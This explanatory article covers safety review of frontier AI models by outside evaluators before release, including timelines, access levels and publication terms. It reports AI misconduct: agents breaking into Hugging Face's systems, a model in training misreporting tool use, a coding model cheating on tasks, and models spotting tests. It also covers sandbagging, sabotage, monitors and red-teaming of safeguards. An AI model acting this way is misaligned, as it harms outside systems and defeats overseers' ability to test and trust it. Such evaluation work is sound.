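# Safety dialogue between AI developers and outside reviewers before release: what it catches and what it cannot guarantee

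## What safety dialogue before release is

In safety dialogue before release, an AI developer shows a new model to people outside the company, hears what they find wrong with it, and decides what to change before the public can use it. By May 2026, five large developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had voluntary agreements with the US government for this kind of testing.

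A typical example began in May 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Safeguards are measures that block or detect harmful use, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Two of the products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, were still months from release, and the institute worked partly on prototypes that OpenAI had not made public. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute found settings that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the configuration. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to make engineering fixes, change how it enforced its policies, or further train the classifiers that detect misuse, but OpenAI kept the decision to launch throughout.

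Pre-release dialogue is exchange between a developer and outside reviewers about a model's safety before the developer releases it to the public. An outside reviewer is a person or organization, not employed by the developer, that tests the model or examines the developer's safety evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the usual process as testing, fixes and more testing, after which the developer decides whether to release the model.

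Safety dialogue differs from approval, which a developer must get from a body with authority before a release may go ahead. UK AISI could report problems to OpenAI in 2025, but it could not approve or block a release because the arrangement was voluntary.

A late failure is a safety problem found after release, or so soon before it that little time remains to fix it. An escaped problem is a late failure that existed while reviewers had access but was found only after release. A flaw that a reviewer reports two days before launch is therefore a late failure but not an escaped problem. A flaw introduced after the reviewers finished is not an escaped problem either, because their review could not have caught it.

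Late failures and escaped problems can be hard to tell apart in practice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government testing body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn the system's architecture. Its team later attacked the released product and found two vulnerabilities that, combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The flaws were late failures, but they were also escaped problems only if they were already in the version CAISI saw before launch, which is unclear from OpenAI's account.

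### The stages of a model's life

In training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It first uses large amounts of text, and later uses methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. During training the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, which may behave differently from the version the public eventually gets. Internal use, in which the company's staff use the model for tasks such as writing code or running experiments, can begin long before release. Towards the end, the developer chooses a launch candidate, adds safeguards and releases it, usually with a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards.

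Until recently, outside evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint shortly before public release, as Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

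Internal use matters because some harms can occur before a model is released to the public. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, that runs unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or sabotages the training of its successor. A test of the final checkpoint would come after the harm had occurred. Other risks come from the company's procedures. For example, its monitoring may not cover every place where staff run the model, and a reviewer who receives only the model cannot check this. Apollo was preparing to do this wider kind of review itself at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but that does not affect the point about timing.

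### The forms of review

Outside testing can mean several distinct activities. The classification below comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It describes one developer's own practice, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they and the companies work together.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusions about what a model can do. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged evaluations of offensive hacking, planning for laboratory work, long autonomous work, and scheming and deception. Outside groups have contributed tests that include a virology exam from the nonprofit SecureBio and the "time horizon" from METR, another nonprofit. The time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

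In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outside reviewers examine how it ran them. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a set of models whose parameters anyone can download. A malicious user could retrain such a model to make it more dangerous in biology or hacking, so OpenAI did that retraining itself to see how dangerous the model could become. Few organizations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat the exercise. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared its methods and outputs, and the reviewers sent back structured recommendations. OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it declined the rest.

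Expert probing relies on the judgement of specialists. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model, which answers every request, even harmful ones, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The specialists worked through biological scenarios they had devised, then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone with their own training and how much it would help a novice.

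OpenAI distinguishes all of these from red-teaming, which is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. ChatGPT Agent also went through red-teaming. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI's engineers wrote fixes before launch. The specialist panel and the attackers examined the same danger in the same product, but the panel judged how useful the model would be without safeguards, while the attackers tested whether the safeguards would hold. A good result in one assessment is therefore little evidence of a good result in the other.

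The boundaries are less clear in practice. OpenAI lists its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately from its three forms of assessment, although it describes UK AISI's attacks on the biological safeguards as red-teaming. In 2024, one critic of the developers instead distinguished red-teaming from evaluation by the effort involved. According to the critic, a red-teamer typically spent about ten hours with a model, while a team of evaluators brought test suites that had taken around 10,000 hours to build. On that view, a system card that mentions outside red-teamers does not show that an outside evaluation took place. Embedded assessors, who are outside reviewers working inside the developer's organisation for weeks or months, can do any of these kinds of work.

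### Who the reviewers are

The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR. Six reviewers come up repeatedly.

- CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The secretary of commerce has made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
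- UK AISI is its British counterpart, a government body that tests both models and safeguards. The two institutes worked as partners on the 2025 tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, as NIST noted in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit. It takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.
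- Apollo Research, about a year old when Apollo Research (2024) described its early work, looks for signs that a model deceives the people in charge of it or covertly works against them.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory. It accepts no payment for its current work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends it workspace, under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
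- Irregular is a specialist security firm, formerly Pattern Labs. It published an assessment of GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed the text.

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline, but OpenAI does not name them, so readers cannot tell from its general terms who pays for any particular assessment by Apollo Research or Irregular.

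### A short history

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023.

After that the practice seemed to become less common. In 2024 a critic complained that METR appeared to have had no special access since those two models, and could find only one recent case of access before release, which Google DeepMind gave to UK AISI. The critic later corrected the complaint, because Google DeepMind had also let outside groups test a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, with the option to turn its safety filters down or off. Outsiders could count only the access that had been made public, so the true number of tests may have been higher still.

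Governments then became involved. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after public release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Nonprofit evaluators again ran tests too, with Apollo Research testing OpenAI's o1 for scheming and METR testing it on autonomous work and AI research tasks, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported.

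All these arrangements centred on a model that was close to release or already released. Events in summer 2026 drew attention to earlier stages. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, leading developers promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research welcomed the promise in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that much would depend on how the companies carried it out. Also in September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

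OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The first assessments concern "models during training and internal use", according to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Several safety researchers found the access much narrower than the September promise, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilots still extend outside review to stages of development that it had seldom reached.

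### The argument for starting early

The case for early dialogue has three steps, and each of them rests on assumptions of its own.

Safety dialogue before release starts from the idea that problems are easier to fix when they are found earlier. A developer that learns of a weakness during training can still change the training data or the rewards. In the week before launch, it may have to choose between a hasty filter and a delay. This reasoning assumes that the problem already exists in the early version in a form that a test can detect, that repairs get harder as launch approaches, and that later training does not undo them.

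Outside review is meant to find problems that insiders miss. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for working with the US and UK government institutes, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that government researchers found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. This reasoning assumes that reviewers bring something the developer lacks, perhaps knowledge of pathogens or a different way of attacking the model, and that they get enough access and time to use it. It also assumes that the developer would not have found the same problem on its own before release.

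The conclusion that early dialogue reduces late failures follows from these two premises only if the developer acts on what it hears and the fix reaches the public release. Reviewers must also find the problems that would otherwise have surfaced late, because even many minor findings will not prevent a serious failure of a kind that nobody tested for. Finally, outside review must add to the developer's own testing. If a company tests less because it expects outsiders to catch what it misses, the number of late failures may not fall.

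## When to start and how much time reviewers need

A developer can bring in outside reviewers before training, during training, when a near-final version exists, or in the last week before launch. Starting later leaves less time to fix problems but gives reviewers a version closer to the one that will be released.

### What each starting point allows

Before training, there is no model to test, so reviewers have to base their advice on forecasts from earlier models. But the developer can still change almost everything about the model. Reviewers can question which training data the developer has chosen, which behaviour it plans to reward, and how it will monitor internal use and protect the model's parameters from theft. They can also agree with the developer on which test results would count as dangerous, before anyone has a stake in the results.

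During training the developer can still change the data and the rewards, or return to an earlier checkpoint. Reviewers now have a model to test, but its behaviour is unstable, and the filters and tools of the final product may not exist yet. In its own review of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an earlier model to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training. The review found that the model in training had invented stock prices, claimed to have used tools it had never called and, in early versions, produced unacceptable sexual content. Anthropic cautioned in the system card that these behaviours were largely still changing and did not directly reflect the final model. An outside reviewer who reported them at the time might have described a problem that further training would remove.

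Reviewers who start with a near-final model can test roughly what the public will receive, including its refusals and filters. The developer can still adjust the filters, add some training or restrict who gets the product. But starting then is too late to address harm from internal use or theft of the model. METR evaluated GPT-5 for the risk that it would greatly speed up AI research, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and survive without human control. It judged all of these unlikely, but noted in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed before it received access. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, outside tests of GPT-5 ended after OpenAI had put the model into broad internal use. xAI told the institute that outside tests of Grok 4 finished before broad internal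 use, but did not name the testers.

In the last week before release, the developer can change a filter's settings, switch off a feature, narrow the launch or postpone it, but retraining and retesting the model would usually take longer. UK AISI worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that final week. Anthropic gave it an early snapshot on 22 September 2025 and released the model seven days later. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concluded that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests and familiar attacks but usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

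### The 20-day standard and the published windows

Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers that sign it, gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard on minimum conditions for outside evaluations, gives the same figure as the time evaluators often need for substantially new systems. A small update to a known model may need less. This account of both provisions relies on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and checked in places. Charnock and colleagues give the same figure for the Code.

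Much of this time goes into work that doesn't show in the final score. An evaluator has to set up access, question the developer, adapt its tests to the new model, fix broken tests, repeat them often enough to trust the average, and read the transcripts. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, illustrates how much checking can change a result. When METR counted every apparent success, it estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be about 3 hours 48 minutes. It then screened 385 runs for cheating with an automated monitor, read the 27 that the monitor flagged, and found real cheating in 14. Counting those as failures lowered the estimate to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty or ambiguous tasks then raised it to about 3 hours 28 minutes.

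Neither correction changed METR's conclusion that the risk was low, and both were small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which ranged from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. A one-hour error might matter much more for a model near a danger threshold.

The table sets published windows against the 20 days. The weekday counts are calculated from the dates or durations.

| Model | Reviewer | Published window | Weekdays | Basis |
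|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | about 5 | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | miclchen, quoting both |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | not named | 1 week | about 5 | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | not named | more than 3 weeks, at most 5 | 15 to 25 | Google DeepMind's account to the Future of Life Institute |
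| Grok 4 (2025) | not named | more than 5 weeks | over 25 | xAI's account to the Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | about 15 | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | from 22 September, less than a week | at most 5 | Future of Life Institute; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 | METR's report |
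| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | about 6 | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | 1 week | about 5 | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen, citing the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week | about 5 | miclchen, citing the system card |
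| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | miclchen, quoting the system card |

Only Grok 4's review window clearly passes 20 days, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's may too. Both figures come from the companies themselves, without dates or testers' names, so the longest windows are also the hardest to check. The rows that rely on miclchen are second-hand, so it is best to check them against the system cards before using them.

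The list is also a skewed sample, because many developers publish no duration. A reviewer who receives a model seven days before launch may test it for only three, so the access window can overstate working time. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's reports on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but the report dates don't show when access began.

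### The GPT-5 calendar

According to miclchen's summary of METR's report, METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The results came 22 days into this 28-day period, which left OpenAI six days for repairs, including three full working days. An evaluation of 20 business days that began on 10 July would have ended on 6 August, the day before release.

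METR found nothing that needed urgent repair, so the short interval caused no visible harm. OpenAI also did not rely on METR alone, as UK AISI had been attacking the product's biological safeguards since May. But a serious finding on 1 August would have left little time to test a fix before launch.

The 20 days in the Code are for evaluation, and time for repairs is extra. If OpenAI had wanted the full 20 days and then two working weeks to fix problems and test the fixes, METR would have needed its checkpoint on 26 June, or the release would have moved to about 21 August. Two weeks is only an example, since changing a filter setting can take a day and retraining can take much longer. It helps to count backwards from the launch and schedule repairs separately.

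METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even tighter schedule. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it received a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about the model and the company. OpenAI provided a second checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November METR learned that the second checkpoint would count as the final one. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The published figures date from after the warning, except for results marked as coming from the early checkpoint.

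METR spent five of those ten days waiting for the critical answers. More METR staff would not have shortened the wait, but OpenAI could have prevented it by answering before access began. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol a setup guide for its coding software and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier pilot. Such preparation leaves more time for testing without changing the launch date.

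### The assessment Apollo Research did not give

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. miclchen, working from the system card, reports that UK AISI had three working days with the model and CAISI had a week. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment at that stage. Apollo has since indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the launch.

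Ready-made tests would have been a poor substitute. Anthropic's own analysis suggested that the model could often tell a test from real use, even when it did not mention this in its reasoning.

A missing assessment should leave a reader's view of the model unchanged, since it is neither a concealed failure nor a pass. How much a clean result should reassure a reader depends on how likely the test was to catch the problem if it existed. To use invented numbers, if a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden flaw, a clean result from a test that would catch the flaw 80% of the time lowers that chance to about 2%. If the test would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. A quick look by a good evaluator can therefore be worth little more than no assessment, which is a reason to respect Apollo's refusal to put its name to one.

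A reviewer may be absent from a system card because it never had access, ran out of time, or could not publish what it found. Readers cannot tell which unless the card gives the reason, as it did for Opus 4.6.

They should also look at how the developer describes outside work as a whole. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 listed "external testing" among the evidence that had turned up no dangerous hidden goals, according to a review that METR (2026) published in March, after the release. Given Apollo's decision, they should ask which tests the phrase covers and how long each lasted.

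A finished evaluation can also have gaps. METR did not examine whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might sabotage OpenAI's own work, so its favourable conclusion about the model does not cover that risk. METR had covered the risk for GPT-5, but this time it explained that a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with the developer.

### Why early findings expire

Reviewers who start early risk testing a model that differs from the one released. Later training may remove weaknesses they report or introduce new ones they had no chance to find. Charnock and colleagues note that even in the 20 business days before launch, a model may change so much that the reviewers' version no longer resembles the product.

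SecureBio's results for GPT-5 show why one version's score cannot stand in for another's. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the version dated 13 July scored 53.7%, and a helpful-only version dated 26 July scored 42.9%. The two versions also differed in their training, so the gap does not measure two weeks of change.

Reviews of a company's internal systems have the same problem. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it during the review, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By the time they finished, their findings described an older version of the system.

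Some work on early checkpoints remains useful after the model changes. METR used an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to find the faulty tasks in its test suite, and that knowledge applied to the final version. Developers can also give reviewers both early checkpoints and launch candidates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, so reviewers could learn about the model on one version and confirm their results on another. xAI reported that it released the same version of Grok 4 that had gone through the final round of safety tests.

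Reviewers can also make an early finding last longer by building a margin into it, provided that someone checks whether the assumptions behind it still hold. METR said that its findings on GPT-5 would probably still hold after a further improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. Three months later, it could ask the narrower question of whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max stayed within that margin, and it judged that the model did. METR then projected the trend six months ahead. Its pessimistic estimate was a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, which it considered still too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. The projection assumed no breakthrough in methods and no exceptional jump in computing power.

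A developer and its reviewers can agree in advance which changes will reopen a finding. The cases above, and some of Anthropic's own tests, suggest these:

- The developer trains the model further, or chooses a different checkpoint for launch.
- A fault comes to light in the version that the reviewers used, as happened with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
- The model gets new tools or a new way of acting. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 operate a computer through its graphical interface, it saw some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text. In one test the model wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet.
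- The default settings change. Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when Anthropic turned off its extended reasoning and set it to low effort.
- The developer alters a filter, or the threshold at which the filter blocks a request.
- An assurance behind the finding stops being true. METR relied on OpenAI's word that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, so a change in that training would undermine METR's conclusions even if every score stayed the same.

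A retest can be much smaller than the original evaluation. If only a filter setting has changed, reviewers need to try new attacks on the filter, but their earlier measurement of the model's coding ability is still valid. Further training could affect everything, so reviewers might begin by repeating a sample of their tests to see whether the results have changed.

### OpenAI's plan for assessment during training

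On 22 September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training and evaluation, not only before launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company was in talks with METR and Redwood Research but had named no partner, date or terms of access. Ten days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. In the later announcement, OpenAI went no further than saying that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

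The agreements of 16 November set some of the missing terms. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and records of misbehaviour that the company's monitors caught. Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded the model for working covertly against its developers. Testing the finished model can reveal such behaviour, but its cause would be hard to trace that way. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, as thezvi reported.

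The Code's benchmark of 20 working days is for evaluating a particular model. The pilots ran longer, with six weeks being 30 working days and Apollo's taking four months, but they assessed a training run, a set of internal tests, and a company's ability to notice deception. None of them guarantees that reviewers of OpenAI's next launch candidate will get 20 days.

OpenAI also has a say in what the reviewers see and when. Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions that it and OpenAI have agreed on, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Even if reviewers start early, they may miss a problem that arises in training outside the agreed period.

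### The case against longer windows

Developers have good reasons to keep review periods short. Longer access can delay a launch, and staff have to supervise the reviewers throughout. Competition makes the delay more damaging, because a company that waits four weeks under a voluntary arrangement cannot be sure its rivals will do the same.

The other worry is that evaluators could leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator with deep access could learn which attacks defeat a company's filters, and how one that works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Reuters reported that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

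The risk of leaks depends more on what reviewers can access than on how many days they have. Four weeks of sending questions to a model through a controlled interface exposes less than one afternoon with its source code. Companies can also limit exposure. When METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept the computers it issued them on the premises. These precautions take staff time, which is scarce close to a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation and adopt standard terms, so that they don't have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch.

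The objection that outside review delays release is harder to answer. A developer can avoid much of the delay by letting reviewers test checkpoints while training continues, but some of their findings will no longer apply to the final version, and they will still need time to test it. The developer has to finish the model at least four weeks before release to give them 20 business days with that version.

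## What reviewers may see, ask and publish

Twenty days of access to a model are of little use if the reviewer has the wrong version or may not publish what it finds. The developer and reviewer need to settle these terms before testing starts, because once a serious problem turns up, the developer has a reason to refuse further access, and under a voluntary arrangement the reviewer cannot insist on it.

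### Model versions

An agreement should name the versions the reviewer will get and say which one is the launch candidate. By default, OpenAI gives assessors the models it intends to release to the public, and it gives them more access when an evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, teams testing hacking and biology had the model both with and without its safeguards. A reviewer who has only the public version may see the model refuse a request and not know whether it could have answered.

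Several assessors of GPT-5 could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This can expose sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Without the reasoning, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a low score means the model could not do the task or held back.

The agreement should also cover what happens to the reviewer's tests and how long access lasts. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention" where an evaluation needs it, and so keeps no copy of the reviewer's exchanges with the model. Otherwise the test questions could end up in later training data, and a good score would then prove little. Continued access to the same version lets other evaluators repeat the work, which Charnock and colleagues say helps protect against developers publishing only their best runs.

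### Training, safeguards and internal results

Reviewers also need information they cannot get by questioning the model. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, the settings of the final product, the developer's own tests, and safeguards. Developers can disclose a little or a lot of each.

The least a developer can offer a reviewer about its own tests is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once gave METR one, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A reviewer who gets the full reports and transcripts can check whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test. The reviewer can also see whether the developer tested the model only with its safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be after someone defeated them.

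Information about safeguards changes how reviewers attack them. Reviewers who can see a filter's score for every attempt can tell how close each failed attack came and concentrate on the weak spots. If they know only that the filter exists, they learn just whether each attack got through. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI such details, including classifier scores and known vulnerabilities.

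The product's settings matter for a similar reason. A model may refuse to answer a question because its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, forbids it. A reviewer who hasn't seen the system prompt could mistake that refusal for ignorance.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels (AL1 to AL3) for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. AL1 is "black-box" access, in which the reviewer sends requests and reads the outputs. AL2 is "grey-box" access, in which the reviewer can also see some of the model's internal workings and has some ability to retrain it. AL3 is "white-box" access, in which the reviewer can examine and alter the model's internal states. The questions in the table illustrate what each level makes possible.

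| Level | Work with the model | Information from the developer | Time | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the reasoning, switch filters on and off | System prompt, topics in the training data, design and performance of filters, assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Will the model explain a dangerous procedure when its refusals and filters are off? |
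| AL2 | Also retrain the model on the reviewer's own data, see the probability of each output word and the filters' responses | Also tool settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Can modest retraining bring out a dangerous ability that ordinary questions miss? |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change internal states, and test the filters separately from the model | Also the contents of training datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Do the model's internal states suggest that it is underperforming on purpose? |

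A modest addition to access, such as the probabilities in AL2, can make rare harmful answers much easier to detect. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box reviewer who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, while a reviewer who can see the probability of that word needs only one query. This works only if the interface reports probabilities for unlikely words, and long answers are harder to assess this way.

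Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They also match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code, though this is their own interpretation. They thought large developers could already offer AL2. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

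Generous terms in one area do not always make up for weak terms in another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, may be very hard to find through queries even if the reviewer has the entire training dataset. A reviewer with three days to read a large disclosure can make little use of it. The levels do not cover staff interviews or the right to publish, so a reviewer with AL3 access could find a serious flaw and still be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

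### Contact with staff

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Documents and written answers mostly cover what the reviewer already knew to ask about. In an interview, an engineer can bring up a problem the reviewer didn't know about, such as a monitoring system that nobody has switched on in one part of the company.

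Reviewers are less likely to hear candid answers from employees if the developer chooses whom they meet or sits in on the conversation. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Employees also need written rules on what they may say, because those who fear breaking a vague rule will probably say less than it allows.

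### Security, payment and conflicts of interest

Developers have good reason to worry about reviewers' security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credit, though the key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

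A developer may refuse to give a reviewer with weak security helpful-only models or details of filters, and without them the reviewer cannot answer the most serious questions about misuse. Very strict security rules can also limit the work, for example by confining a reviewer to the developer's computers without its own testing tools. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the task requires, and logs of what each reviewer opened.

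Payment mostly affects how far readers can trust a result. OpenAI's rule that pay never depends on the findings removes the most direct incentive for a favourable report, but a reviewer may still want to be hired or invited again. This applies even to METR, which is unpaid and whose *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that give it access. Experts quoted by Reuters also questioned the independence of reviewers chosen by the companies.

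Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An agreement should require reviewers to disclose such ties, past payments and any talks about a job or takeover. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a mild conclusion reflects the evidence or the reviewer's interests.

### The right to publish

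In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. The contracts let assessors use their work for noncommercial research and publication on two main conditions. Assessors must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and they must submit any text to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it.

The definition of confidential information covers the assessor's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and all outputs of "non-public models", which are models, including particular versions and snapshots, that OpenAI has not released by the date the assessor wants to publish. An assessor that finds a flaw in an unreleased model therefore needs OpenAI's permission to describe it. If OpenAI never releases the model, there is no launch to end this restriction. OpenAI scrapped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn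 2026 over safety concerns, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted. Under these terms, an outside assessor could not have published findings on that model without OpenAI's approval.

Another extract, apparently from a different agreement, is looser. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts noncommercial research based on the publicly available version.

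OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The first extract does not limit the review to those grounds, so an assessor relies on OpenAI's stated practice as well as the contract. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, so the clause does not stop publication altogether. But those reports cannot show what OpenAI refused to approve or what assessors left out because they expected a refusal.

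Some reviewers write a private report before a public one. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report with the full findings, then wrote a public version limited to what the companies had approved for disclosure.

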